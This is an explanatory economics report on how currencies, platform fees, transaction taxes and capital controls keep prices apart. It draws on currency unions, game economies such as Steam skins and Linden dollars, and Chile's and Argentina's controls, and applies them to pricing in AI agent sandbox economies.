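If floating currencies push prices apart, fixing the exchange rate should bring them together. Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon tested this in *Currency Unions, Product Introductions, and the Real Exchange Rate* (2012), using the online prices of nearly 120,000 products from Apple, IKEA, H&M and Zara in up to 85 countries. Each company sells identical goods in many places, so the study could compare prices for the same product.

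| Currencies of the two countries | Average price gap | Products within about 1% of the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 8% | over 60% |
| Separate, with a fixed exchange rate | 12% | 7% |
| Separate, with a floating exchange rate | 19% | under 5% |

A fixed exchange rate narrowed the average price gap but rarely made prices equal. Denmark ties its krone closely to the euro, yet the companies charged different prices there than in the euro zone. Ecuador and El Salvador use the US dollar, and more than 40 percent of products there cost the same as in the United States. In countries that peg their own currency to the dollar, less than 10 percent of products did.

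Countries that share a currency may be alike in other ways, so the best evidence comes from a country that switched currencies. Latvia adopted the euro in January 2014, after years of fixing its own currency to it. Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon (2014), in *The Price Impact of Joining a Currency Union*, followed thousands of Zara products through the change. The share with nearly the same price in Latvia and Germany rose from 6 to 89 percent, and the median price gap fell from 7 percent to zero.

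Prices were equal because companies chose to set one price for the whole euro zone, not because of arbitrage. Apple would not deliver orders from its German website to Madrid. The site either sent the customer to the Spanish site or refused the address. Companies kept a single price even though it earned them less in countries with higher sales tax. A €100 product left the seller €84.03 after sales tax in Germany, where the rate was 19 percent, and €81.30 in Portugal, where it was 23 percent. Zara, however, kept two price lists within the euro zone, with Spain and Portugal about 25 percent cheaper than the rest.

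Cavallo and colleagues are unsure why companies behave this way. Customers may get angry when they can easily see that people in a neighboring country pay less. Companies may also keep a separate price list in case a fixed exchange rate ends. European Union law is unlikely to be the reason, because it does not require equal prices and Denmark and Sweden are also in the EU.

A shared currency does less to equalize the prices of other goods. Kang describes a study in which Beck and colleagues used barcode data from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, which all use the euro. Prices changed abruptly at the border for about three-quarters of the products. The strong results for Apple and Zara may therefore apply mainly to large companies that post their prices online.

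Giving agents in a sandbox economy their own credits could therefore separate prices even if 100 credits always exchange for $1. A company selling the same dataset on both sides might charge $50 outside and 6,000 credits inside, even if it would find it awkward to list the two prices as $50 and $60. The effect could be weaker than it was for shoppers in Latvia, because agents can convert currencies instantly and would notice the difference. But a seller worried that the fixed rate might end would still have a reason to keep two price lists.

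If the credit's dollar value floated, the dataset would also have the same problem as the shoes in Windsor. If the seller posted a price of 5,000 credits and the credit then lost 10 percent of its dollar value, the price inside would fall from $50 to $45 until the seller changed it. Sellers that use software to set prices could correct this within seconds, so such gaps would matter most where contracts fix prices for months.

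The unit of account should matter less for a GPU hour that many firms can trade across the boundary. Traders would keep its price within the no-trade band whether sellers quoted it in credits or dollars, as long as the traders could convert the credits reliably.

### Why the gaps last for years

Economists have usually estimated that a gap between two countries' overall price levels takes three to five years to shrink by half. If halving takes four years, about 1.4 percent of the remaining gap closes each month. Rabe and Waddle found that this half-life averaged around three years between 1960 and 2015, and calculated that it fell by 1.5 to 3 years over that period.

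These figures cover haircuts and rents as well as tradable goods. They also combine goods whose prices converge quickly with goods whose prices converge slowly, which account for most of the gap that remains after a few years. For individual categories in the American and Canadian data, Gorodnichenko and Tesar found average half-lives of 20 months between US cities, 23 months between Canadian cities and 34 months across the border.

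Obstfeld and Taylor showed that leaving out the no-trade band also makes arbitrage look slower than it is. The bands they found were about as wide as common estimates of transport costs. Juvenal and Taylor (2008), in *Threshold Adjustment in Deviations from the Law of One Price*, studied 16 sectors in nine European countries and also found adjustment times much shorter than three to five years once they allowed for a band.

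Exchange rate movements may explain much of the extra time that price gaps take to close across a border. When Gorodnichenko and Tesar corrected for these movements in data on American and Japanese cities, gaps between the two countries closed about as fast as gaps within the United States. This suggests that slow shipping is not the main cause of the delay.

### Slow news and slow ships

A merchant can act on a price gap only after hearing about it, and then the goods still have to travel. Ordinary price data rarely show which delay matters more. The economist Claudia Steinwender separated the two delays by studying cotton prices in New York and Liverpool before and after the transatlantic telegraph opened in 1866. Until then, news crossed the ocean by steamship and typically arrived about ten days old. The telegraph cut this to about a day, while the cotton still went by ship.

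The gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool became smaller on average and much less volatile. New York merchants had been using old news to guess what cotton would sell for in Liverpool, and had often shipped too much or too little. With fresher news they guessed better, even though they still had to predict the price on the day the ship arrived. So slow information can keep prices apart by itself, and faster information narrows the gap even when delivery is as slow as before.

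### Goods delivered as data

A dataset or a piece of software can reach the buyer in seconds, without a ship or warehouse. Agents that search constantly would also remove much of the ignorance that lets price gaps persist today. Kang reports that Boivin and colleagues found a border effect even between American and Canadian online booksellers. They attributed it to prices that seldom changed, customers who didn't know about cheaper foreign shops, and uncertainty about shipping. Software could largely remove all three causes for a book delivered as a file.

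But a seller can still charge two prices, and they are easy to enforce for data. Suppose a dataset costs $50 outside a sandbox and the equivalent of $80 inside. If the licence allowed resale, a trader could buy one copy for $50 and sell copies to every buyer inside, whereas someone importing GPU hours has to buy another unit for each sale. Competing resellers would soon push the price far below $50 on both sides, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to forbid resale, even if they charge everyone the same price.

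A licence can also limit use to one account or one side of the boundary, much as Apple's website checked the delivery address. If the seller can detect breaches, it can keep the $30 gap as long as it wants, even if the data could cross quickly. A rival could still force the inside price down by offering agents a similar dataset for $55.

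## Game currencies and items sold for real money

Online games have had markets in digital goods since the late 1990s. The company that runs each game writes the software, so it decides what players can trade, what fees they pay, and whether they can turn what they own into ordinary money. In 2012 the European Central Bank distinguished three designs. Some operators ban any exchange with ordinary money, some sell their currency but don't buy it back, and a few let users exchange it in both directions.

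### Gold that players may not sell

EverQuest, a game launched in 1999 by a Sony subsidiary, is set in a fantasy world called Norrath, where players earned platinum pieces by hunting monsters. Sony considered everything in Norrath its property and treated selling it for dollars as theft, but players sold platinum anyway. The buyer paid through an auction site, and the two players' characters then met in the game, usually somewhere discreet, to hand over the platinum.

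In *Virtual Worlds*, Castronova (2001) collected the results of 616 of these currency auctions. On average, a platinum piece cost 1.07 cents. From a survey of more than 3,600 players, he estimated that a typical character gained money and equipment worth 319 platinum pieces, or $3.42, per hour of play. Surveyed players who had jobs earned an average of $20.74 an hour at work.

Nobody could take a sword out of Norrath, so the link between the two economies ran through people's time. Quiggin (2005), in *The EverQuest economy*, argues that people keep entering the business of selling game money until the exchange rate has fallen far enough to remove the profit. Using Castronova's estimate, the price would settle at:

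price of a platinum piece = hourly pay that sellers will accept / 319

If enough people were willing to play for $1 an hour, the price would fall to about 0.31 cents. A game currency's dollar value therefore depends partly on wages in the poorest places with a good internet connection.

By 2009 this had become an industry. Barboza (2009) describes young people in China working long hours in cramped rooms, collecting gold in games such as World of Warcraft for customers in the United States and elsewhere. Kotaku's *Chinese Gov't Tries To Officially Ban Gold Farming* gives estimates of $500 million a year and 400,000 workers. If both were right, workers brought in an average of only $1,250 a year. World of Warcraft's operator, Blizzard, forbids the trade and can ban accounts involved in it. Bans act like a tax on sellers, because a seller who expects to lose a tenth of the gold must charge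 about 11 percent more for the rest to earn the same revenue.

Platinum's price fell 26 percent, from 1.33 cents in May 2001 to 0.98 cents in September. Prices inside Norrath fell too, with Castronova's index of 29 items, priced in platinum, dropping 13 percent between the second and third quarters. Together, the two declines cut the dollar cost of a typical item by roughly a third. Platinum became cheaper even though each piece bought more in the game, which should have made it more valuable to someone paying in dollars. Castronova attributes the falling item prices to items never wearing out, so the stock kept growing as players hunted. The falling exchange rate fits Quiggin's argument about new sellers, but players may also have become less willing to pay.

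### Money that can enter but not leave

Some operators responded to the grey market by selling game money indirectly. Since 2015, Blizzard has sold a token that players can resell to each other for gold. At launch it cost $20 in the United States, and whoever bought it with gold could use it for a month's subscription, which otherwise cost $15. EVE Online has a similar item called PLEX. These items let players get game money for dollars or use game money to cover their subscriptions, and the company never pays out cash.

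Suppose the token sells for 200,000 gold. Anyone can then legally get 10,000 gold per dollar, so an illegal seller must offer more to attract customers. If farmers add a lot of gold to the game, players will bid more of it for each token, and a dollar will buy more gold. If Blizzard raises the dollar price of a subscription, players will also pay more gold for a token, because it now saves them more money.

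Steam, the computer game shop run by Valve, has a much larger one-way market. Players of Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike 2 trade "skins", which change how a weapon looks but not how well it works. On Steam's own market, buyers pay from a Steam Wallet and sellers receive wallet funds. Players can add money to the wallet dollar for dollar and spend it on games or more skins, but can't withdraw it. The same skins also sell for cash on independent sites, where the seller still transfers the skin within Steam to the buyer's account.

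Sellers on Steam face a conversion wedge, meaning a fee, tax, delay or quota on moving value across a boundary. *CSTrader* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Steam takes about 15 percent of each sale, while Buff, the dominant cash site in mainland China, typically charges 1 to 3 percent. A player who buys a skin must also wait seven days before trading it again.

Skinbase's *CS2 Marketplace Price Spread Report* (2026) lists one rifle skin, "B the Monster" in medium condition, at $183.04 on Steam and $123.91 on the cash site CSFloat on 20 June 2026. CSFloat charges sellers 2 percent, according to the review site CSDB. The two sales compare as follows:

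| | Steam | CSFloat |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $183.04 | $123.91 |
| Fee | $27.46 | $2.48 |
| Seller receives | $155.58 in wallet funds | $121.43 in cash |

A seller who is indifferent between the two must value a wallet dollar at 78 cents. More generally, sellers are indifferent when:

Steam price / cash price = (1 − cash site's fee) / ((1 − Steam's fee) × cash value of a wallet dollar)

With fees of 2 and 15 percent, this gives:

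| Cash value of a wallet dollar | Steam price above cash price by | Cash price below Steam price by |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 15% | 13% |
| $0.90 | 28% | 22% |
| $0.80 | 44% | 31% |
| $0.74 | 56% | 36% |

The fees alone would make Steam's prices 15 percent higher. For the median item of the 8,661 in Skinbase's data, Steam's price was 55 percent above the lowest outside price, a discount of about 35 percent for cash buyers. If the outside sites all charged 2 percent, as CSFloat does, a wallet dollar would have to be worth about 74 cents to explain that gap, or 73 cents if Steam calculates its 15 percent on the amount the seller receives. An undated list of outside sites on CSMarketCap's *Buff Market* shows average discounts of 29 to 38 percent, but it is unclear which price they are measured against.

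The lock-in probably accounts for less than the remaining 26 cents. Skinbase compares asking prices, not completed sales, and takes the cheapest of at least four outside sites, which makes the gap look larger than it would on a typical site. Outside buyers also take a risk, since Valve doesn't recognise transfers made outside Steam, according to *CS2 Skin Market Crash* (2025). They would expect a discount for that even if sellers could withdraw their wallet funds.

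People who want to buy games can profit from the gap. They can pay $123.91 for the rifle skin on CSFloat, wait out the seven days, and sell it on Steam for $155.58 in wallet funds, or 80 cents per wallet dollar. This trade raises the CSFloat price and lowers the Steam price, but the skin may lose value during the wait, and the scale of the trade depends on how many games people want. Someone with $183.04 in a wallet can do the reverse, buying the skin on Steam and selling it on CSFloat for $121.43, or 66 cents per wallet dollar. A player who values a wallet dollar at between 66 and 80 cents gains from neither trade.

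A Steam wallet dollar resembles a stablecoin that customers can mint but not redeem. It can't be worth more than a dollar in cash, because anyone can add a dollar to a wallet for a dollar, but it can be worth much less. Skinbase's data fit this, since Steam was the more expensive market for 98.8 percent of items.

### Valve's rule change of October 2025

Knives and gloves are the most valuable items in Counter-Strike 2. Players used to get them by buying them from each other or by opening virtual cases. Each case needs a key costing about $2.50, and about 0.26 percent of cases contain a knife or gloves, so players who open cases spend an average of about $960 on keys for each knife or pair of gloves.

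On 22 October 2025, Valve updated *Counter-Strike 2* to let players exchange five skins of the next rarest grade, Covert, for a knife or gloves. This linked the prices of Covert skins and knives, which previously had little to do with each other. According to Hypebeast's *$2 Billion USD Wiped From ‘Counter-Strike 2’ Market Due to Game Update* (2025), a Covert pistol skin that had cost about $12 soon sold for over $85, while a standard Flip Knife fell from just under $600 to about $275. Five of the pistol skins would have cost about $60 before the change and about $425 after it. That is more than the Flip Knife, presumably because the exchange is partly a lottery and can produce more valuable items.

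*CS2 item market loses nearly $2B in value overnight* (Orland, 2025) and Hypebeast both report that the total value of Counter-Strike items fell by about $2 billion from just over $6 billion. *Counter-Strike's skin market has been decimated by Valve* (Patterson, 2025) estimates that the total halved to $3 billion within 48 hours. Such totals are recent prices multiplied by the number of items in existence. Owners could never have sold everything at those prices, so their real loss was less than $2 billion.

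A student in Hong Kong interviewed by The Young Reporter had paid about 13,000 yuan for a knife on Buff, hoping to resell it at a profit. After the update it was worth 5,999 yuan. Some prices recovered in November. Prices could fall on both Steam and Buff without arbitrage, because the two sites trade the same knives and Valve had made knives easier to get everywhere. The seven-day lock prevented people who had bought just before the update from selling while prices were falling.

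Even the largest trading sites appear to have had no warning, and Valve had not commented publicly by 27 October. Valve's user agreement treats items as licences, not property, according to Trellis' *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Loot Box Gambling Allegations*. In a lawsuit filed in 2026, which CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve* also covers, New York's attorney general challenges part of that view and accuses Valve of enabling illegal gambling. She argues that skins are "something of value" under state law because players can sell them, including for cash on outside sites.

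### Linden dollars, which users can buy and sell

In Second Life, a virtual world run by the company Linden Lab, users make clothes, furniture and houses and sell them to each other for Linden dollars. They can trade these for US dollars on the LindeX, the company's exchange, and send the proceeds to a PayPal account, as Linden Lab's *Buying and selling Linden dollar* explains. The exchange's users include shoppers buying Linden dollars and creators cashing out their earnings.

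A US dollar bought about 235 Linden dollars in May 2013, according to modemworld.me's *ToS changes FinCEN and speculation* (2013). The personal finance site SuperMoney says the rate typically stayed between 240 and 270 over a decade, but it doesn't publish the underlying data. By those figures, the Linden dollar's value typically varied by about 12 percent over ten years, while platinum pieces lost 26 percent of their value in four months.

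Legal exchange in both directions probably helps keep the rate steady, since users don't have to worry about bans or fraud by strangers. But Linden Lab also issues the currency, so it can create more and sell it whenever strong demand pushes the price up. We therefore can't tell from a steady rate how much traders contribute to keeping it steady.

Outside conditions can still affect prices in Second Life when the exchange rate floats. A designer who wants $20 for a virtual house has to charge 4,800 Linden dollars at a rate of 240 per US dollar and 5,400 at a rate of 270. If the designer has to pay rent in US dollars, a weaker Linden dollar is a reason to raise the price, even if nothing has changed inside the virtual world.

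The exchange also has limits. Linden Lab's *New Adjustments to Monthly Process Credit Limits* announced monthly caps on cashing out that vary by account, on top of existing caps on buying and selling. The company cited its legal obligations and the risk of fraud, and expected the caps to affect few users. If many creators hit their caps at once, some would presumably accept a worse rate from anyone who could still cash out, much as Korean traders used money changers. Users may not buy Linden dollars through channels the company hasn't approved, according to the Second Life Wiki's *Linden Dollar*.

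### China's restrictions on Q coins

The Chinese internet company Tencent introduced Q coins in 2002 so that users of its messaging service could buy ringtones, virtual flowers and game items. It sold them for one yuan each and gave some to successful players for free. Fowler and Qin (2007) report in *QQ* that other game sites began accepting the coins in 2006, that some people bought CDs and makeup with them, and that gamblers used them to turn winnings into cash. Tencent hadn't planned these uses. Small online traders resold the coins at a discount.

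In February 2007, 14 Chinese ministries and the central bank told companies to stop trading virtual currency for real money. They were worried about money laundering and weaker control of the yuan. Tencent reduced how many of its coins users could send each other and stopped exchanging game winnings for coins. The coins' resale price then rose by as much as 70 percent within weeks.

The changes cut off a source of cheap coins, and a trader told Fowler and Qin that supply had shrunk. This would explain why the price rose even though coins had become harder to use or sell. The resale price was about 0.8 yuan at the end of March, so if it had just risen by 70 percent, it had been about 0.47 yuan before. The restrictions therefore moved it closer to Tencent's official price of one yuan, and few people would pay a trader more than that.

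In June 2009, the government issued formal rules. Marbridge Daily's *China Regulates Virtual Currency Market* (2009) summarises them:

- Virtual currency can buy only virtual goods and services from the company that issued it.
- A company that issues a currency may not run an exchange for it.
- Game operators must block transfers of currency between accounts.
- They may issue currency only in return for legal tender, which rules out giving it away as a prize.
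- They must report every quarter how much is outstanding.

The game designer Koster (2009) pointed out that these rules were meant to protect the yuan, not to stop gold farming. Trade in virtual currency in China came to nearly $2 billion in 2008. An industry expert quoted in China Daily's *China bars use of virtual money for real goods trading* (2009) said this was too little to destabilize the financial system, but that continued growth could change that.

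The rules did not cover items such as weapons and costumes, so players could still sell those. Chinese players now sell Counter-Strike skins for yuan on Buff, which belongs to NetEase, one of the country's largest game companies. Officials also had to repeat the ban on exchanging virtual currency for real money. Niko Partners' *New MOC Rule for Virtual Currencies in China* describes the later rule, in force from May 2017.

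### How AI agents differ from players

The operator of a sandbox economy would control it much as Valve controls Steam. The operator could change fees, waiting periods or the supply of a digital good overnight, and people outside who owned that good would gain or lose. Firms would probably demand stronger contracts than players get before letting their agents hold anything valuable there.

Farming would carry over to agent economies too, and more strongly, because someone running agents could start thousands within minutes, whereas gold farmers had to hire and house workers. Suppose an operator pays 319 credits an hour for a simple task, and an agent that can do it costs 20 cents an hour to run. If anyone can add more agents and sell the credits, the price of a credit will fall towards 0.06 cents, as Quiggin's argument implies. An operator that hands out credits at a fixed rate would in effect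 tie their value to the cost of running an agent.

AI agents can also trade in markets like these. Shi and colleagues tested AI trading agents on past Counter-Strike prices from 25 September to 15 November 2025, a period that includes Valve's rule change. The market index fell 15.6 percent. Agents built on four of the seven language models made money, at most 7.6 percent, and the other three lost less than the index. But the test covered only seven weeks, and the researchers set a fee of only 2 percent and assumed the agents' trades didn't move prices, so the results are weak evidence that agents would earn the same in practice.

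Game economies are a poor guide to demand in AI agent economies, because players want items for fun and status, and many like them to be hard to get. When prices fell in Norrath, some players complained that the game had become too easy. Quiggin adds that if every player buys better equipment, nobody enjoys the game more than before. By contrast, a company can use the computing time or data its agents buy to produce something, and it benefits from lower prices even if its competitors pay less too.

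Most of what agents buy could probably be used outside the sandbox, whereas a Counter-Strike knife is useless outside Steam. If an hour of GPU time were 35 percent cheaper on one side of the boundary, firms could move their work there or resell the hour on the other side. A price gap as large as Steam's is more likely for things that are useful only inside the sandbox, such as a better place in its queues.

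## Taxes and capital controls that hold prices apart

Steam's fee keeps prices apart as a side effect of earning money for Valve. Governments have sometimes charged similar fees to separate markets. In 1978 the economist James Tobin argued that money moved between currencies too easily. If a central bank cut interest rates to help its own economy, investors sent their money to countries with higher rates. In an address reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), he proposed to "throw some sand in the wheels" by taxing every currency exchange.

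### Why a small toll deters short visits

With a tax of 1 percent, an investor who changes dollars into German marks and later changes them back pays about 2 percent in total, however long the money stays in Germany. To make the move worthwhile, German investments must pay more than American ones by:

extra annual return = 2 × tax rate / years abroad

A total tax of 2 percent on moving money into a country and back out is equivalent to 730 percentage points a year if the money stays for a day, 8 points if it stays for three months, 2 points if it stays for a year, and 0.2 points if it stays for ten years. The tax therefore creates a no-trade band for interest rates, in which three-month rates in the two countries could differ by several points before anyone gained by moving money.

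Davidson (1997) objects in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient* that a tax of the usual proposed size would barely deter speculators and would probably deter trade and arbitrage more. With a 1 percent tax, someone who expects a currency to lose 10 percent of its value next week still expects to make about 8 percent after paying the tax twice. An importer with a 3 percent profit margin loses a third of that margin by paying the tax once. Tobin didn't want to burden trade, but he saw no way to exempt it, because people would disguise financial transfers as payments for goods.

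### Sweden taxes brokers, and trading moves to London

Tobin wanted all countries to charge the same tax, but Sweden taxed share trading on its own. The buyer and the seller each paid 0.5 percent from January 1984 and 1 percent from July 1986. The government halved the tax in January 1991 and abolished it that December.

Swedish shares fell 2.2 percent on the day the government announced the transaction tax and 0.8 percent on the day it announced the increase, according to Umlauf (1993), *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, cited in Campbell and Froot (1994), *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*. A tax on every future sale of a share should lower the price investors will pay for it, though other news may have contributed to the falls.

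The tax applied only if a Swedish broker handled the trade, so foreigners could avoid it by trading in London or New York. Among shares that foreigners were allowed to own, Stockholm's part of the trading fell from 47 percent in 1988 to 40 percent in 1991, then rose to 50 percent in 1992, after the tax had ended. Comparable figures for the years before 1988 don't exist. A group of large American institutions paid an average of 1.36 percent in tax for buying and selling Swedish shares in 1987, and 0.26 percent in 1990, although the official rate was 2 percent in both years. Moving money offshore to avoid the tax cost Swedes three times as much as the tax on buying and selling, so many of them traded less instead.

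Sweden's tax therefore probably did more to move trading than to separate Stockholm's prices from London's. Britain's 0.5 percent tax was harder to escape because it applied whenever a British share changed owners, wherever the trade took place. Investors could still buy untaxed assets with similar payoffs, though. A sandbox operator could follow Sweden by taxing only trades on its approved exchanges, or follow Britain by taxing every change of ownership in its own records.

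In 1989 Sweden also taxed trades in bonds and short-term debt. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, report that each side of a trade paid at most 0.015 percent, and only 0.0005 percent on debt with less than 45 days to run. The lower rates on shorter debt were meant to make a series of short loans cost about the same as one long one, so the tax lacked the bias against short-term holdings that Tobin wanted. Dealers who earn tiny margins on many trades can't afford even a tiny tax on each, and annual turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor to 532 billion in one year. Trading in interest-rate options disappeared.

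In theory, such taxes could make prices either more or less steady, because they deter both people who buy only because a price is rising and people who buy because it has fallen too far. Supporters often expect steadier prices, but the evidence for this is weak. Barr and Sellin found that daily returns on Swedish Treasury bills varied slightly less while the tax was in force, but the statistical significance of this result depended on an assumption that their own tests rejected. Lindgren, in *Transaction Taxes and Stock Market Volatility*, compared 14 countries' stock markets over 11 years and found that volatility neither rose nor fell steadily with the tax rate.

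### Chile's interest-free deposit

Chile came closer to the tax Tobin had in mind. In the early 1990s its high interest rates were attracting foreign money, which pushed up the peso and hurt exporters. From June 1991, anyone who borrowed abroad had to deposit 20 percent of the loan at the central bank without interest. In 1992 the central bank raised this to 30 percent and kept the deposit for a year, even if the loan lasted only a month.

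Suppose a company borrows $100 abroad at 6 percent. It deposits $30 and has $70 to use. The interest on the deposited $30 comes to $1.80 for the year, or 2.57 percent of the $70. If the company repays the loan after a month, it still loses that $1.80 and has only a month in which to earn it back. De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés (2000), in *Controls on Capital Inflows*, give a simple formula for the cost, where u is the share of the loan that must be deposited:

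extra annual return = foreign interest rate × u / (1 − u) × (months of deposit / months of loan)

The results closely resemble those of a 1 percent Tobin tax:

| Time the money stays | Extra annual return needed, 1% Tobin tax | Extra annual return needed, Chile's 30% deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 points | 30.9 points |
| 3 months | 8 points | 10.3 points |
| 1 year | 2 points | 2.6 points |
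| 3 years | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |

These figures are approximate. For a three-month loan, the paper's measures of the cost range from about 7 to 11 points. The cost also fell when foreign interest rates fell, and until 1995 companies could reduce it by making the deposit in yen, because they gave up less interest on yen than on dollars.

The deposit created a visible no-trade band. Between 1994 and 1997, three-month Chilean notes paid between zero and about 3 points more than dollar deposits, after subtracting the cost of insuring against exchange-rate changes. The upper limit was far below 10.3 points, probably because an investor could make the deposit once and then keep renewing a three-month note.

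Short-term debt fell from 19.4 percent of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 4.8 percent in 1997. De Gregorio and colleagues found no sign that total capital inflows had fallen. Borrowers apparently switched to longer loans, as the table would suggest, though some may only have relabelled short loans as long ones. Most of the decline came after 1995, when the central bank was closing loopholes. For instance, it exempted loans below $200,000 in December 1996 and cut that limit to $100,000 three months later. The effects on interest rates and the peso were small or unclear.

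The deposit also cost small and new companies more than large ones. Large companies could sell long-term bonds abroad, which kept their cost low, while small and new ones could usually borrow only for short periods.

### Argentina's frozen accounts and the way out through New York

Argentina tried to stop money from leaving, whereas Chile taxed incoming money. In early December 2001, with the peso still fixed at one dollar, the Argentine government limited bank withdrawals to 250 pesos a week per account and blocked most transfers abroad. According to the press, people opened about 500,000 new accounts within two days, and the government then applied the limit to each person instead.

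The new rules still let people use frozen deposits to buy shares. Auguste, Dominguez and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-border trading as a mechanism for implicit capital flight*, describe how savers used this to get their money out legally:

1. Use a frozen bank deposit to buy shares of an Argentine company in Buenos Aires.
2. Exchange them for the company's depositary receipts in New York.
3. Sell the receipts for dollars.
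4. Keep the dollars in an American bank.

Before the freeze, shares and receipts cost almost exactly the same. Between 3 December and 10 January, the receipts were on average 17.9 percent cheaper than the shares, so a saver who moved 100 pesos this way got about $82. At the peak, the receipts of the energy company Perez Companc were 53 percent cheaper than its shares. Almost all of the price change happened in Buenos Aires. In the first week, shares with New York receipts rose 13.9 percent in Buenos Aires and other Argentine shares rose 9.4 percent, while the receipts fell 1.3 percent.

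Traders could have bought the cheap receipts, exchanged them for shares and sold those in Buenos Aires. But they would have been paid in pesos they couldn't take out of Argentina, the same problem arbitrageurs had with Korean won. Savers who moved their money abroad were selling their pesos to somebody else, so the deposits stayed in Argentine banks under new names.

The price gap was much larger than the value of escaping the controls. In the week before the devaluation, the largest gap for Perez Companc was 54.7 percent, including trading costs. Auguste and colleagues attribute 9 points to the difference in value between cash and frozen deposits, and 40 points to the expected fall in the peso. That leaves 5.7 points for the value of getting money abroad. This estimate is unreliable, because the same subtraction gives a negative number for eight of the ten companies with data. It also depends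 on how far savers expected the peso to fall. The devaluation then raised the official price of a dollar from 1 peso to 1.40, which lowered the peso's value by only 29 percent. If savers had expected that rate, escaping the controls would account for much more of the gap.

Other countries show the same pattern in milder form. Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen (2009), in *International financial integration through the law of one price*, studied shares that trade both at home and abroad. They found narrow no-trade bands, especially for heavily traded shares, and gaps outside the bands closed quickly. Controls on outflows made shares more expensive at home than abroad, while controls on inflows made them cheaper at home. Stricter controls had larger effects. Their 2006 working paper adds that binding controls, meaning those that stopped people from doing something they wanted to do, widened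 the bands and made gaps last longer.

The law is a poor guide to whether a capital control is binding. Auguste and colleagues compared price gaps in 1999 with several indexes of how strict countries' controls were. Countries with stricter controls had larger gaps, but the relationship disappeared when they left out Colombia and India.

### A toll on converting credits

In the GPU example, an hour costs $2.00 outside, moving it across the boundary costs $0.10, and traders can exchange 100 credits for $1 in either direction. Suppose the operator now keeps a share t of each conversion.

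A trader who imports an hour spends $2.10, sells the hour for credits and converts them to dollars. If the inside price is worth p dollars before the toll, the trader receives p × (1 − t). The trade breaks even when:

p × (1 − t) = 2.10, so the upper edge is 2.10 / (1 − t)

A trader who exports an hour has to buy credits first. Getting p dollars' worth of credits now costs p / (1 − t), and taking the hour out costs another $0.10. The hour sells outside for $2.00, so the trade breaks even when:

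p / (1 − t) + 0.10 = 2.00, so the lower edge is 1.90 × (1 − t)

| Toll | No-trade band | Importer's result at 230 credits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.90 to $2.10 | gains 20 cents |
| 5% | $1.81 to $2.21 | gains 8.5 cents |
| 10% | $1.71 to $2.33 | loses 3 cents |

An inside price of 230 credits still attracts imports with a 5 percent toll, but not with a toll above about 8.7 percent. If the operator charges 10 percent only for turning credits into dollars, the band runs from $1.90 to $2.33. Inside prices could then stay well above outside prices but not far below them, much as controls on outflows made shares more expensive at home.

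A toll protects the sandbox from small shocks, but much less from large ones. Suppose the inside and outside prices are both $2.00, and the outside price rises to $2.15. Without a toll, exporters would push the inside price up to at least $2.05. With a 10 percent toll, exporting is profitable only if the inside price is below about $1.85, so the shock doesn't move the inside price. But if the outside price doubles to $4.00, exporters will push the inside price up to at least $3.51 even with the toll, compared with $3.90 without it.

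If the sandbox regularly imports GPU time, a percentage toll slightly magnifies the effect of outside price shocks on inside prices. With a 10 percent toll, a $1 rise in the outside price raises the inside price by $1.11, because the importer also has to cover the toll.

The wide band makes inside prices less informative. With a 10 percent toll, an hour of computing time could cost anything from 171 to 233 credits inside while the outside price stayed at $2.00, so agents could learn little from the inside price about what everyone else pays. The toll also prevents useful trades. An agent willing to pay $2.30 would go without an hour that costs $2.10 to supply, and the operator would collect no toll.

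Traders also have a reason to evade tolls. A 10 percent toll on 230 credits is 23 cents, so traders gain from any way around it that costs less than that. A firm with spare credits could give them to a firm that needs them and receive dollars outside the system. A toll on money alone would also miss traders who took their earnings out as goods, as Tobin feared. Chile's central bank spent years closing such loopholes, and software agents could probably find new ones faster than Chilean companies did.

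### Quotas, delays and halts

With a toll, the operator knows roughly how large a price gap can last, but not how much will cross the boundary. A quota limits how much crosses, but once traders have used it up, the gap can keep growing, as it did with Korea's limits on sending money abroad and the cap on turning SK Hynix shares into New York receipts. A quota is therefore better if the operator mainly fears a sudden outflow of money, and a toll is better if it mainly fears that agents will pay far too much. A toll also earns money for the operator, whereas the profit from a first-come, first-served quota goes to the fastest agents. The operator could keep some of that profit by auctioning the right to cross.

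A delay slows the closing of a price gap without adding a fixed charge. *Why the Tobin Tax Can Be Stabilizing* argues that a transaction tax steadies markets by making traders react more slowly rather than by reducing how much they trade. If so, an operator could get the same benefit by making everyone wait a day. Like Tobin's tax, a one-day wait hardly affects a firm that plans to stay in the market for years, but it prevents anyone from entering and leaving within an hour.

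Long delays do more harm. Chile made foreign investors wait three years before taking their capital home, then cut the wait to one year in 1992. De Gregorio and colleagues say the waiting period kept many institutions out and made Chile's markets much less liquid.

People who expect a halt have a reason to leave before it starts. Argentines withdrew more than $15 billion from their banks between July and November 2001, including $1.3 billion on 30 November, just before the freeze. They had other reasons to withdraw, including the likely devaluation. The government called the restrictions temporary, but the main ones lasted a year. By contrast, the five-second halt during the flash crash followed rules the exchange already had. An operator that set the maximum length of a halt in advance would give agents less reason to rush out, although any bad news would still affect prices when trading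 resumed.

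## What AI agents could trade on both sides of a sandbox boundary

Tolls and quotas matter only if agents have something worth moving across the boundary. AI agents already trade in several kinds of market, which differ greatly in what can enter or leave.

### Agent markets, from sealed to open

The most tightly sealed sandbox is a simulation Microsoft built to study markets with AI agents on both sides. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had some agents shop for up to 100 imaginary customers and others sell for up to 300 imaginary businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Customers value an order at twice the average price of the dishes, but only if the restaurant has everything they asked for, such as live music. If the dishes cost $20 on average and an agent pays $18, its customer gains $22 if there is live music and loses $18 if there isn't.

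When agents saw the three best matches, those built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists of search results made agents choose worse. With 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 65 percent for Sonnet 4 and by 4 percent for GPT-4o. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. Newer models may compare offers more carefully.

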